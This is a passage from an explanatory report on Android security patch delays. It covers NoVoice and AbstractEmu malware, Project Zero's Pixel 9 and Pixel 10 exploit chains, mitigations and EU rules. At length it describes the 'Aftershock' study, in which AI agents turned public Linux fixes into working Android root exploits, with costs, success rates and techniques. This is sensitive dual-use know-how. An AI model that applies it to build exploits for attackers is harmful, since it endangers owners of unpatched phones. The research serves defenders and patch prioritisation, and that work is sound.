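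The 2.3 million figure counts downloads, and the number of rooted phones is probably much lower. McAfee's *Operation NoVoice*, a shorter article for the public, says it is unclear how many devices the campaign affected. None of the recovered exploits worked on phones with a patch level of May 2021 or later, which rules out any phone running Android 12 or newer, since Google released Android 12 later that year. In December 2025, about 31% of active devices ran Android 11 or older, and some of those will have had updates after May 2021. But people who installed the apps may have had older phones than average, since McAfee found the highest infection rates in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Algeria, India and Kenya, where cheap and unsupported phones are common.

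### How the criminals' targets differ from those of spyware vendors

| | AbstractEmu | NoVoice | Samsung spyware chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered or reported | October 2021 | March 2026 | December 2022 |
| How it reached people | Apps in several stores | Apps on Google Play | One-time links in text messages |
| Targets | Anyone, in 17 countries | Anyone, mostly in Africa and India | Selected people in the United Arab Emirates |
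| Age of the known bugs | About 1 to 6 years | About 5 to 10 years | About 3 and 11 months |
| Zero-days | None reported | None reported | Four, by Google's count |

A spyware customer wants a particular person's data and has to attack whatever phone that person uses. If the phone is new and fully updated, an exploit for a bug from 2016 won't work. The spyware vendor therefore needs zero-days or very recent n-days, usually including a browser exploit, and tries to keep them secret by using them on few people.

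The people behind AbstractEmu and NoVoice didn't need to reach specific people, so they could offer an app to millions and take over only the phones on which their exploits worked. They also needed no browser exploit, because the victims installed the apps themselves. Each victim was probably worth little to them, but they could keep using the same exploits for years, and they lost less if someone discovered the malware. Most of their victims could not get a fix or had not installed it, and many of NoVoice's victims lived in countries where a new phone is a major expense.

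The history of the binder bug suggests that the two groups overlap. An activist with an unsupported phone is exposed to old exploits as well as new ones, so a government could attack that phone without buying a zero-day.

The evidence of criminal use is much weaker for newer phones. The exploits that McAfee recovered from NoVoice would not have worked on the phones in the Graz survey, all of which came out in October 2022 or later. But many of those phones had known bugs that a malicious app could reach directly, which is what a campaign like NoVoice needs. Criminals would still have to turn the bugs into exploits, and they would have less to copy than the developers of AbstractEmu did. Maar and colleagues noted that most public write-ups focus on GPU drivers, and that far less is publicly known about how to exploit other drivers.

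## Two Pixel exploit chains and the attempts to speed up patching

The Graz survey left out Google's Pixel phones, where fixes should arrive fastest because Google develops Android, designs the phones' main chips and ships the updates itself. Project Zero has built two exploit chains for these phones for research, one for the Pixel 9 and one for the Pixel 10. Google Project Zero (2026) built the first partly to find out whether taking over a media decoder, the software that converts audio and video files into a form the phone can play, is of practical use to an attacker. The work also produced a detailed record of how long each fix took.

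### The Pixel 9 chain

The chain was zero-click, meaning the phone's owner did not have to tap or open anything. Google Messages transcribes an incoming audio message before the owner plays it, and the phone will use any decoder it has, including one from Dolby that most Android phones carry. A bug in that decoder, CVE-2025-54957, let a malicious message run code in the restricted process that handles media. From there, the researchers took control of the kernel through CVE-2025-36934, a bug in BigWave, a driver for the Pixel 9's video hardware.

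The work took less time than the researchers had expected. After three weeks of preparation, one of them found the Dolby bug in under two days. Another found the BigWave bug in less than a day, using a tool that had taken about four weeks to build. Google Project Zero (2026) estimated that writing the exploits took about eight person-weeks for Dolby and three for a basic version for BigWave. Two defences should have slowed the work, but the Pixel 9 had no seccomp filter on the decoder, although Android's standard code includes one, and the feature that hides the kernel's location did not work on Pixel phones because of a problem known since 2016.

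| Bug | Reported | Details public | Fixed on Pixel | Days from report to Pixel fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolby decoder | June 26, 2025 | October 15, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 193 |
| BigWave driver | June 20, 2025 | September 19, 2025 | Early January 2026 | About 200 |
| Pixel 10 video driver | November 24, 2025 | After the fix | February 2026 | 71 |

Users of laptops running Google's ChromeOS got the Dolby fix first, on September 18, 2025. The Pixel team told Project Zero that it didn't receive the fix from Dolby until October 8. Project Zero published the bug a week later. On November 12, 139 days after the report, Samsung became the first phone maker to patch it. Pixel owners got the patch 54 days after that, when the bug had been public for 82 days.

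The BigWave bug was also public throughout those 82 days, so anyone could read about both halves of the chain while a Pixel 9 had no fix for either. An attacker would still have had to write the exploits, which was about 11 person-weeks of work by Project Zero's estimates. A small team with the same skills could have finished in time.

Low severity ratings probably contributed to the delay. Android rated the Dolby bug moderate because the decoder runs in a restricted process, while Samsung rated it critical. Android also rated the BigWave bug moderate at first, because an attacker needed to control a more privileged process before reaching the driver. Both ratings depended on another barrier holding, but the chain combined the two bugs to get past both barriers. Dolby suggested in its advisory that the decoder bug was a risk mainly in combination with other known Pixel bugs. Project Zero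 rejected this because almost every modern attack needs another bug to reach the kernel. It had told Dolby that exploit vendors appeared to have such bugs for most Android devices.

Google raised the BigWave rating to high in September 2025. It has also changed its rating rules so that future bugs like Dolby's will count as critical.

### The Pixel 10 chain

The Dolby exploit needed only small changes to work on a Pixel 10 that lacked the January update. The newer phone had no BigWave driver, but it had another video driver by the same developers. Two researchers read its code for two hours and found that it did not limit how much memory a program could ask to access. A program could request a range that included the whole kernel and then change the kernel. The full exploit took less than a day to write.

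This time Google rated the bug high severity and fixed it in 71 days. According to Google Project Zero, it was the first Android driver bug this researcher had reported that was patched within 90 days. (The team's own tracking table for 2025 lists 73 days rather than 71.) But Google took 98 days to fix another Pixel 10 bug reported one day later.

The record for 2026 is worse. Google Project Zero's table for the year lists six bugs reported to the Pixel team in March and April. Google fixed one in 85 days and another in 95. The other four were still open on November 3, two of them after 231 days. The table does not give their severity, so they may be minor. Even so, the 71-day fix looks more like a good result for one serious bug than the new usual pace.

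### Standard kernels and updates through Google Play

Google's Generic Kernel Image would not have sped up any of these three fixes, because the two video drivers are separate from the standard kernel core and the Dolby decoder is not part of the kernel. The image helps only with bugs in the core, such as the epoll one, and even then the phone maker has to ship the new build.

Drivers are the larger problem in practice. Google's threat analysts have caught attackers using 16 Android driver bugs since 2023. Project Zero recommends making drivers easier to update separately, rewriting the most vulnerable ones in safer languages such as Rust, and letting fewer processes reach them.

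Google can update some parts of Android through its Play system without going through phone makers. The March 2026 bulletin included CVE-2026-0006, a critical bug that could let an attacker run code remotely without the owner doing anything. Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026) explains that the bug was in a media component that Google can update through Play. The Dolby decoder handles similar files, but phone makers add it themselves, so Google cannot update it this way unless the companies change how they license and ship it.

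### Closing off parts of the Mali driver

Google and Arm have tried to make some driver bugs unreachable, so that attackers cannot use them even on phones that lack the fix. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs*, published in December 2025, describes how the two companies sorted the requests that programs can send to the Mali driver into three groups. Ordinary apps can still make the requests they need in normal use. Only debugging tools and apps that developers have marked for debugging may make requests that measure GPU performance. Google wants to block the third group, which contains obsolete requests and requests meant only for GPU development.

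Google introduced the rules gradually to avoid breaking apps. It began with a few system apps and only logged the requests it planned to block. Once it was confident that nothing would break, it applied the rules to all apps by default. Developers can still ask for a permanent exception.

These rules would probably have helped against CVE-2023-26083, the Mali bug that the Samsung spyware chain used to leak kernel addresses through performance tracing. Ordinary apps don't need performance tracing. The rules are much less useful against bugs such as CVE-2022-38181, because the faulty code managed memory that apps share with the GPU and need in order to draw.

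Adoption is another limit. About 45% of Android devices use the Mali driver, and each phone maker has to list the requests for its own version of the driver and add the rules to its firmware. Arm began supplying an official list with driver version r54p2. A phone that gets no updates won't get these rules, and the rules don't protect the DSP and video drivers. But on phones that have the rules, they also block bugs that nobody has found yet.

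### Larger bulletins and longer early access

Google issues full bulletins quarterly and reserves the months between them for urgent bugs. According to Android Authority, Google judges urgency by real-world threat, such as whether a bug is part of a known exploit chain, rather than by severity rating.

The bulletins of late 2026 did not fit this plan. October's had 25 fixes, according to Arghire's *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (2026). November's had 216 by Cybernews' count, compared with two a year earlier, according to SecurityWeek's *Android Update Patches Critical Remote Code Execution Flaw* (2025). December should have been one of the four large months, but it had 85 fixes, and Infobae's *Google corrige 314 fallas de seguridad en Android y Chrome* (2026) reported that Google knew of no attacks using those bugs. Google had not confirmed any attacks using November's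 most serious bug either. A phone maker that had planned its testing around the quarterly bulletins would have received the autumn's largest bulletin in November, a month meant for emergency fixes.

Once a bulletin is out, phone makers have little time before attackers can read the fixes. In its April 2026 bulletin, the Android Open Source Project promised to publish the patches' source code within 48 hours. Cybernews noted that attackers with AI tools can then reverse-engineer the patches relatively quickly. Some phone makers will have an update ready by then, but others promise updates for their cheaper phones only every two or three months. Even Google distributes the December fixes to its own phones gradually, depending on the model. Its February 2026 update skipped the Pixel 6 and Pixel 7, according to Android Central's *Google's February Android update confirms a big shift for older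 Pixels* (2026), though Google still considered those phones compliant with its security requirements.

Early access is supposed to make up for this. According to GrapheneOS, phone makers now get patches up to three months before the bulletin instead of one month, and they may ship them early if they keep the details and source code private. A maker that uses the whole period could protect its customers before the source code comes out. But GrapheneOS says only Pixels and Samsung's flagship phones get some of the fixes early.

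Once one phone maker has shipped a fix early, attackers may not need the patch leak that critics usually warn about. GrapheneOS says members of its community have reverse-engineered patches from the updated files. If so, an early update protects the people who install it but increases the risk for those whose phone makers wait for the bulletin.

GrapheneOS wants Google to publish the source code shortly after phone makers receive the patches. That would let small projects ship fixes sooner and pressure slow phone makers, but it would also make it easier for attackers to study bugs that are still unpatched on most phones. GrapheneOS has a stake in the argument, because it ships fixes early and presents itself as the safer choice.

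### Earlier notice of reported bugs

Project Zero responded to the patch gap by announcing bugs earlier. Since July 2025, about a week after reporting a bug, it has published a short notice naming the vendor, the product and the dates. Willis (2025) explained that the notice should alert downstream companies that a fix may be coming and encourage them to talk to their suppliers. It contains no technical details that would help an attacker find the bug.

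Under the policy that Google Project Zero (2019) describes, the 90-day deadline and the 30-day wait after an earlier fix are unchanged. The 30-day rule is awkward when many products share the same code. Dolby's fix reached ChromeOS in September, so Project Zero published in October, when no Android phone had it. But waiting for every phone maker would be impractical because some phones never get an update, and it would give companies less reason to hurry.

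The Dolby bug was among the first covered by the new policy, but phone makers were still slow to patch it. They learn from an early notice that a bug exists, but they can't ship a fix until the supplier sends it. Early notice would have helped even less with the Mali bugs of 2022, because Arm had already released corrected drivers and phone makers had not adopted them.

The policy has at least shown what information is missing. Linux developers fixed all five kernel bugs in the 2026 table within 7 to 31 days, but the column for the first user device known to have the fix is marked "Unknown" for all five. Only one of the Samsung bugs in the 2025 and 2026 tables has a date in that column. Samsung fixed that bug, which was in its image software, on October 7, 2025, and the first phone known to have the fix, a Galaxy S24 Ultra, got it three weeks later.

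### Memory tagging

Memory tagging makes some bugs harder to exploit even before anyone fixes them. The processor labels each small block of memory with a tag, and a program needs the matching tag to use the block. The system can change the tag after a program releases the memory, so a program that then uses the old address will usually have the wrong tag, and the phone can stop it. The protection is incomplete because tags sometimes match by chance.

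Pixel phones have had the hardware for this since the Pixel 8, but Google turns it on only for people who choose Advanced Protection, Android's strictest security mode. Apple uses a similar technology on its new devices and has accepted the expense and the loss of performance. Project Zero criticized Google for leaving its other Pixel customers without the protection.

Memory tagging would not have stopped the whole Pixel 9 chain. Project Zero expected Apple's version to make a bug like BigWave's harder to exploit, but not the Dolby bug, because Dolby's decoder manages its own memory. A simpler measure blocked the Dolby bug on iPhones and Macs, where the decoder was compiled with automatic checks that prevent it from writing past the end of a buffer. Project Zero has so far been unable to exploit the bug there. Dolby could add the same kind of protection on Android.

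The Pixel 10 driver bug would probably have got past tagging too, because the driver gave the program access to kernel memory. There is a similar problem with the Mali bugs that let an app keep access to whole pages after the driver released them. Turning tagging on for everyone would still help with many ordinary use-after-free bugs, including those that are public but not yet patched on a given phone.

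### European rules

The European Union's ecodesign regulation sets legal minimums for updates to smartphones and tablets placed on the EU market since June 20, 2025. Makers that provide updates must keep offering them free of charge for at least five years after they stop selling a model. They must also deliver a security update within four months after the source code for the operating system's update becomes public.

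This should mean fewer abandoned phones in future, but it doesn't help models that makers stopped selling before the rules applied. The time limit is also generous. Google's Pixel phones got the Dolby fix less than four months after ChromeOS did, a delay that Project Zero called alarming. Because the period starts with the operating system's update, a chip vendor's fix could wait a long time before the period begins. The regulation's wording may also leave a loophole, since it applies to makers "if they provide" updates and does not clearly require them to produce any.

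Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that learn attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and more information within 72 hours. Had this rule applied in 2022, it might have forced an earlier response to the Mali bug that Arm had marked as exploited and Samsung had not patched. But the reports go to the authorities, not to phone owners, and the rule does not cover a known bug that nobody has been caught exploiting. From December 2027, manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities "without delay" during a product's support period, which will usually be at least five years. The law does not specify a deadline in days for these fixes.

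### What companies changed in 2026 because of AI

Some companies sped up their updates in 2026 because AI helps attackers write exploits, but the clearest examples are Chrome and iOS, not Android phones. Kumari reports in *Why your devices may get more security updates* that Google cut the time between major Chrome releases from four weeks to two. In June, Apple released some security fixes before the next planned version of iOS and said that AI was helping people develop hacking tools faster.

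Google is also testing two Chrome security releases a week and developing a way to update parts of the browser without a full restart. *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) attributes the more frequent releases to AI helping attackers analyse bugs more quickly. These changes can block the first step of an exploit chain that starts in Chrome, but they can't fix kernel bugs, and they help users of Samsung's browser only when Samsung adopts the new code.

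On Android itself, Google has mostly added protections that owners have to switch on, and these don't deliver patches sooner. Help Net Security's *Android's strictest security mode gets a three-hour timeout* (2026) describes changes to Advanced Protection that reached Android 17 in December. Owners can now pause the mode for three hours before it turns back on automatically, and companies can require it on their employees' phones. USB protection, which becomes a separate option, could have helped against an attack like the one on the student's phone in Serbia, but only if the owner had turned it on beforehand.

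AI may have reduced the number of fixes that older phones receive. According to GrapheneOS, Google now finds most Android vulnerabilities itself, largely with AI, and has told phone makers that it will adapt far fewer of the fixes for older Android versions. Google would adapt fixes for the bugs it finds only if they are critical and it considers them an imminent risk, and only for Android 16 and 17. Serious bugs that outsiders report would still get fixes back to Android 14. CyberInsider noted that Google had not publicly documented the change or replied to its questions, so GrapheneOS is the only source for it.

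The change would affect fixes for Android's own code, not those that reach phones through Linux's long-term kernels. But if GrapheneOS is right, a phone on Android 14 or 15 could install every update it is offered and still lack fixes that attackers can study in newer versions of Android.

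## AI agents that turn Linux fixes into Android exploits

Faster patching matters more if AI can turn a published fix into a working attack before phones receive the fix. Shehada and Qian, of the University of California, Riverside, tested this on Android in *Aftershock* (November 2026). They gave AI agents public Linux fixes and got working exploits for 17 bugs. A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321 in AI model fees. The fixes took a median of 181 days to get from Linux to Google's Pixel phones.

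### How the agents worked

An agent here is a language model that can run commands, read the results and try again without a person directing each step. Shehada and Qian used a setup that an attacker could reproduce. All their agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Each agent received the title, description and code of a Linux fix, along with the source code of an Android kernel that lacked it. It worked on a virtual Android phone, with root access for debugging.

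The agent first had to trigger the bug from an ordinary app. Earlier tests of AI on desktop Linux often switched off some of the kernel's defences and supplied a program that triggered the bug, but Shehada and Qian did neither. If the agent succeeded, they told it to build an app that used the bug to become root, stop SELinux from blocking anything and read a protected file. They suggested no techniques, and they blocked web search and almost all other internet access so the agent could not copy a published exploit.

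The agent then submitted its app to a separate program, which installed it on a fresh virtual phone with Android's normal defences switched on. The agent could not see or control this phone. The program put a new secret in the protected file and checked whether the app had read it. If the app failed, the agent received only a short explanation and could submit another version.

This test shows that an app took over the phone, but not which bug it used. A second language model therefore reviewed the code and records of each successful app and concluded that all 17 used the assigned bug. That conclusion is less certain than the test result because it depends on a model's judgement. If the model was wrong about an app, that app would still be a working exploit, but for a different bug.

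One of the defences, hiding the kernel's location in memory, was also weaker than it sounds. Shehada and Qian noted that the method Project Zero (2026) used to bypass it on Pixel phones also works on the virtual phones.

The experiment started with a malicious app already on the phone, so it covered only the last step of an attack. That starting point is realistic for criminals who spread malicious apps, as NoVoice's operators did, but a spyware vendor that infects phones through links would also need a browser exploit.

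### From 10,301 bugs to 17 exploits

To save money, Shehada and Qian considered only fixes with CVE numbers. There were 10,301 of these from January 2024 to September 2026, a period in which Linux developers made more than 200,000 changes. The first AI review of the fixes with CVE numbers cost $749, and the researchers estimated that reviewing all the changes would have cost about $15,000. An attacker who reviewed every change could start earlier, because a fix often gets its CVE number days or weeks after it becomes public.

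| Stage | Bugs left | Model cost of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Linux bugs with CVE numbers | 10,301 | None |
| In code that an ordinary app might reach | 1,233 | None |
| Might corrupt or leak memory | 612 | $749 |
| Present and apparently reachable in an Android kernel | 152 | $416 |
| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 | $1,129 |
| Turned into a verified exploit | 17 | $26,477 |

The first filter used a list of source files and no AI. It removed 88% of the bugs, because Android leaves out much of Linux and blocks apps from using much of the rest. A language model then read each remaining fix to see whether the bug could corrupt memory or reveal its contents. For each bug that could, a model searched Android kernel releases from the year before the fix for one that contained the bug and seemed to let apps reach it.

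The agents failed to trigger 114 of the 152 bugs that passed these checks. In more than 60% of the failures, an ordinary app lacked the necessary permission. In about 20%, the Android kernel had the affected feature switched off. The agents usually discovered these obstacles quickly, at a median cost of $2.70 per bug. Android's restrictions therefore still protect phones from most Linux bugs, however skilled the attacker is.

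The agents produced one verified exploit for roughly every 600 Linux bugs, or about one for every two months of the period. The exploited bugs were unevenly spread, with six CVE numbers from 2024, one from 2025 and ten from 2026. The total number of Linux CVEs also rose, from 2,439 in 2025 to 5,031 in the first nine months of 2026.

The list of source files covered only the core kernel that Google builds for all newer phones. The agents never attempted bugs in Mali or Qualcomm drivers, which attackers have used more often than core kernel bugs. Those drivers are easier for apps to reach, but an agent would probably have to practise on a real phone because a virtual one lacks the hardware. The 17 exploits are therefore weak evidence of how well agents would do with the drivers that spyware vendors favour.

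### What an exploit cost

The median of $321 covers only the 17 successful attempts, which together cost $6,488. The researchers spent another $20,692 on the 21 bugs that the agents could trigger but not turn into a verified exploit, and about $1,590 on screening and on bugs the agents never managed to trigger. The total was $28,770, or $1,692 per exploit. The higher figure is a better estimate of an attacker's costs, since nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed.

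The $1,692 depends heavily on the spending limit the researchers chose. They stopped work on a bug once the model's fees reached $1,250, and 16 of the 21 failed attempts reached that limit. Those 16 account for about $20,000 of the total. A lower limit would have reduced spending on failures but lost some of the more expensive successes. A higher one would probably have produced more exploits, because several attempts were close to working when they reached the limit.

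An attacker might also learn to drop unpromising bugs sooner. The agents spent an average of $26 triggering the bugs that they later failed to exploit, compared with $9 for those they exploited. Shehada and Qian think this is because bugs that are hard to trigger are often hard to exploit too.

The total leaves out the researchers' time, a server with 128 processors, the test phones, and later work to make the exploits more reliable and adapt them to other kernels. A team that had to build the whole system would therefore pay much more than $1,692 for its first exploit. That figure is a better guide to the cost of each additional exploit.

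The 14.3 hours is also a minimum, because it includes only periods when an agent was active and starts when the agent begins trying to trigger the bug, after the screening. But an attacker with enough money could run several agents at once instead of waiting for one bug to fail before trying the next.

### Why the other 21 attempts failed

In 14 cases, the agent reached the spending limit before it had a working exploit. It could often corrupt memory using debugging tools, but not from an ordinary app without them. In another two cases, the exploit worked during development, but the agent reached the limit while trying to make it pass the blind test.

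In the remaining five cases, the agent stopped because it could not find a usable route to root. One bug, for example, could damage only unused padding at the end of a network packet. Perhaps nobody could use these five bugs to take over a phone.

Timing caused much of the trouble. Some bugs occur only when two operations collide within a very short interval, and an app that mistimes them may crash the phone. In one case, the agent's exploit worked when a debugging tool paused part of the kernel at the right moment. When the exploit ran as an ordinary app, it either missed the interval or crashed the kernel.

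The agent came closest with Bad Epoll, the 2026 flaw in the same code as the bug Cytrox's customers used. The agent's app gained root access and turned SELinux off, but damage to the kernel froze the app before it could finish reading the file. Shehada and Qian counted this as a failure because the app never passed the blind test.

Three of the bugs on which the agents failed, including Bad Epoll, already had public exploits, so the number of exploitable bugs is higher than the agents' 17 successes. Shehada and Qian suspect that agents would waste less time on dead ends if they had some advice on kernel exploits. An experienced attacker could give them that advice.

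### Did the model remember the exploits?

People had published exploits for ten of the 38 bugs before the experiment. The agents succeeded on seven of these ten, but on only ten of the other 28. Although the agents could not look up the published exploits, the model may have learned about some of them in training.

Another explanation for the difference is that a published exploit proves a bug is exploitable, whereas some of the other 28 bugs may not be. The ten successes on bugs without a published exploit are better evidence of what the agents can do without an example to follow.

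*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same university, tested the effect of memory on an easier task. It gave an agent the fixes for 100 bugs that people had exploited in Google's kernelCTF contest. The agent only had to crash the kernel, on an ordinary Linux system without Android's restrictions on apps.

The agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, crashed the kernel with 56 of the bugs in a single run. Each bug took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average, including the failures. Repeated runs raised the number to 64, and further attempts did not increase it.

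The model's training data ended in September 2024. It succeeded on 58.6% of the bugs fixed before then and 52.4% of those fixed later, a difference small enough to be chance, so memory seems to explain little of that result. This doesn't rule out memory in *Aftershock*, which used a newer model and required complete exploits, but it makes memory a less likely explanation for most of the successes.

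The agents in *Aftershock* triggered a quarter of the bugs they attempted, a lower share than in Pu and colleagues' study. They had to work from inside an Android app, on bugs that had not been selected because they were known to be exploitable. Timing was a problem in both studies. Pu and colleagues' agent crashed the kernel with 29% of the bugs that depended on two operations colliding, compared with 65% of the rest.

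They also found that a vague description gives a fix only limited protection. The agent crashed the kernel with six of the eight bugs for which the developer's message explained how to trigger the problem, and with six of the 13 for which the message did not acknowledge a problem that anyone could trigger. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an attacker with an agent could use fixes as inconspicuous as Kysela's sound-driver change.

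The exploits in *Aftershock* mostly used published methods, but Shehada and Qian also identified five strategies or techniques that appeared to be new. Several exploits, for example, first turned off SELinux, which made debugging features available, and then used those features to find the information needed to gain root access. In another, the app timed the kernel's response to tell whether an attempt had worked. The agents had to work around Android's restrictions because many methods that work on desktop Linux use features that Android denies to apps.

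### Moving the exploits to real phones

Shehada and Qian ran each of the 17 exploits ten times on fresh virtual phones. Five worked less than 80% of the time, so they asked the agents to improve them, which cost $606 in total. One of the five went from four successes in ten runs to ten in ten for less than $8. Another still worked only three times in ten after the agent had spent $305 on it.

After this work, seven exploits succeeded every time and another eight succeeded at least eight times out of ten. The median success rate was 90%. The two least reliable exploits, which both depended on very precise timing, worked three times and once.

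Phones run many versions of the kernel, so an attacker also has to adapt each exploit. The agents tried to move each of the 17 exploits to a newer version of the same kernel branch and to a neighbouring branch, and all 34 attempts succeeded. The median cost was about $12 for the same branch and $33 for the neighbouring one. Some exploits cost much more to move. One cost $838 because it relied on something the other kernel lacked, and the agent had to redesign part of it.

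The researchers then tried nine of the exploits on a Pixel 9 and a Pixel 10, which they loaded with official firmware that still contained the bugs. They did not test all 17 because a person had to load the firmware and recover the phones. Agents produced working exploits in 12 of 14 trials, including all six on the Pixel 10. They exploited each of the nine bugs on at least one phone. Both failures involved the same bug on the Pixel 9, where timing differences kept the exploit from working from an ordinary app.

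The 12 successes show that an agent could adapt an exploit well enough to pass the test on a phone, but not how often the exploit would work on that phone afterwards. One of the bugs exploited on both Pixels had an exploit that worked in only one of ten runs on the virtual phone.

The results also don't apply directly to Samsung phones. *From graphics driver to root shell* (Pazukhin, 2026) describes four extra layers of protection in Samsung's kernel. If an attacker who can already read and write a Galaxy phone's memory tries the simple ways of taking control, the phone crashes and restarts. Attackers have bypassed these protections in real attacks, but Shehada and Qian did not test whether their agents could.

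### Six months to reach a Pixel

Shehada and Qian also traced the fixes for the 17 bugs through Google's kernel branches and Pixel firmware. When Google patched a monthly branch of its standard kernel, the Generic Kernel Image, it did so a median of 21.5 days after the Linux fix. But many branches never received the fix, often because Google had stopped supporting them. When the researchers included the unpatched branches they could measure, the median delay was at least 71 days.

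The fixes then took much longer to get from Google's kernel to its phones. The median for Pixel firmware was 181 days, based on only eight cases, each a single bug on one phone model. All eight took more than 60 days, and four took more than 180. In another nine cases, the phone still had no fix when the study ended, after a median of 154 days.

Eight cases on two models are too few for a precise estimate, and other phone makers may be faster or slower. But the comparison with AI does not depend on the exact median. An agent that took ten times as long as the median in the experiment would need about six days, while even the fastest Pixel fix took more than two months.

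The median falls only to 149.5 days when counted from the bug's public CVE entry rather than from the fix. An attacker who read new CVE entries instead of following Linux's development would therefore have lost little time.

#### Updated kernels that still lacked the fix

Part of the delay came from Google's dated release branches. A phone can keep receiving updates from an old branch that lacks a fix after Google has added the fix to a newer branch. For example, Google had a branch with the fix for CVE-2026-31648 on July 1, 2026. By September 15, the Pixel 10 had received three firmware releases, two of which updated the kernel, but it still had the bug.

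In four of the eight cases, the phone got the fix only when Google moved the phone to another dated branch. By then, the fixes had been in Google's common kernel for 196 to 304 days, and four or five firmware releases had come out without them after a suitable kernel version was available.

Of the 17 bugs, 14 had not appeared in an Android Security Bulletin, including the three involved in those four cases. Shehada and Qian suggest that without a bulletin entry, nobody had a clear reason to add a fix to the old branch, so the fix had to wait for the next general update. This fits the history of the binder bug, which Google listed only after learning of a possible attack.

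#### How often a new update was already exposed

The researchers found that 64.1% of the Pixel firmware releases they examined shipped with at least one of the 17 bugs that already had a public CVE entry. An owner who installed every update immediately would still have been exposed to a known, exploitable bug much of the time.

Shehada and Qian also argued that the 17 exploits could have given an attacker unbroken access to the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 from their release until October 2026. The 64.1% figure does not fully support this claim. About a third of the firmware, when released, contained none of these bugs that already had a public CVE entry. An attacker relying on those entries would therefore have had gaps in access, at least until the next bug became public. The attacker might have filled some of those gaps with vendor driver bugs, which the study did not cover.

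Google and phone makers could use the same method to decide which fixes to ship first. The researchers paid $1,164 in model fees to narrow 10,301 bugs to the 152 that seemed relevant to Android. A large company could easily afford even the full $28,770 it took to learn that 17 of them could give an app control of a phone. But it would still have to build, test and ship the updates, and those steps accounted for most of the delay.

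### GhostLock and Dirty Frag

Two of the 17 bugs attracted wide attention in 2026, which makes them useful tests of whether publicity speeds up a fix.

GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is a use-after-free in the part of Linux that gives priority to urgent tasks. According to SecurityWeek's *15-Year-Old Linux Vulnerability ‘GhostLock’ Earns Researchers $92k From Google*, the bug was in the kernel from 2011 until Linux developers patched it in April 2026. The security company Nebula found it with its own AI tool, VEGA, according to Linux Magazine's *New Vulnerability Discovered in Linux Kernel*.

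The fix drew little notice at first. On July 8, Orgis (2026) wrote to a mailing list for open-source security problems that the bug had not yet come up there, and asked whether people had given up trying to keep track of serious Linux flaws.

By then, Nebula had published an exploit that it described as 97% reliable. ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* reports that GhostLock was the second step in a chain called IonStack. The first was a Firefox bug that let an attacker run code and escape the browser's sandbox. Such a chain supplies the remote entry that *Aftershock* left out. Someone also adapted a GhostLock exploit to the OPPO Find X6 Pro, a phone running Android 15, according to CraftedSignal's *Public Exploit for Linux Kernel Use-After-Free Vulnerability CVE-2026-43499* (2026).

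Shehada and Qian's agent triggered the GhostLock bug for about $7. Its finished exploit worked nine times out of ten on virtual phones, and the agent adapted it to both Pixels. Pixel owners received the fix 62 days after researchers published an explanation of how to exploit the bug on Android. In that time, an attacker could have used the explanation and would have had little need for an AI agent to work out the exploit from the Linux fix.

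#### A bug that Android was supposed to block

Dirty Frag combines two bugs, and Shehada and Qian's agent used one of them, CVE-2026-43284. The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* explains that it lets a program with read-only access to a file change the copy that the kernel keeps in memory. Dirty Pipe had a similar effect in 2022.

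Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered Dirty Frag, had planned to withhold the details until Linux distributions had a patch ready. But someone else broke the embargo, and Kim published the details and a working exploit on May 7, 2026, at the maintainers' request, according to *Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284, CVE-2026-43500), Second Linux Kernel LPE in a Week* (NewMaxx, 2026). Attackers therefore had an exploit for desktop computers and servers without having to study the fix.

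GrapheneOS told users they were safe because Android's standard SELinux rules blocked Dirty Frag and two similar bugs. Shehada and Qian's results contradict this for ordinary Android. Their agent's exploit started in a normal app, worked in all ten runs on virtual phones and took over a Pixel 10 with Android 16. Of the 17 exploits, it cost the least to adapt, at less than $2 for each new kernel.

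GrapheneOS may have been judging the published exploits, which were written for desktop Linux, while the agent found another way to reach the same faulty code. The SELinux rules may also have differed between the versions. Shehada and Qian's result shows that a phone maker can't safely dismiss a Linux bug just because the existing exploit fails on Android. They did not test GrapheneOS itself, which has additional defences, so the result doesn't show that its users were at risk.

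#### Did publicity help?

Google fixed these two bugs sooner than the others. In the three cases involving them, the fix reached Pixel firmware a median of 96 days after a suitable Android kernel became available, compared with 161 days in the other five. Publicity may have helped, but eight cases are too few to be sure, and some of the difference may have come from when each phone moved to a new branch.

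Other bugs remained unpatched despite public warnings. The latest Pixel firmware the researchers examined still lacked a fix for CVE-2026-64560, 44 days after someone published an exploit that worked on a Pixel 10 Pro. Two more bugs, BadGarbage and IPV6_FRAG_ESCAPE, were unpatched on September 15, although people had publicly discussed their relevance to phones in July. The agents exploited all three on a real Pixel.

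#### Reports of real attacks

There are no known reports of attackers using GhostLock or Dirty Frag against phones. Root.cz's *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota*, a Czech report on Nebula's exploit, noted that nobody had yet recorded a real attack with GhostLock. For Dirty Frag, EIP's *CVE-2026-43284* lists 45 public exploits and cites the security firm VulnCheck for attacks in the wild, but does not mention phones. Linux servers and desktops were also vulnerable, and the public exploits already worked on them.

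The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks happened, because investigators usually discovered the earlier Android exploits only after someone had used them. Google did warn in September 2026 that attackers might be using a bug against Pixel phones, but that bug was in the modem, according to Business Today's *Pixel phones targeted in zero day attacks*.

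## What AI exploits cost for known bugs and for new ones

Shehada and Qian's agents turned public fixes into Android exploits for $1,692 each. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents searched the Linux kernel with no fixes to guide them and produced exploits for $1,279 each. OpenAI's agents had a stronger model and an easier target, so the lower figure doesn't show that new bugs are cheaper to exploit than known ones.

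### Known bugs in Firefox and Windows

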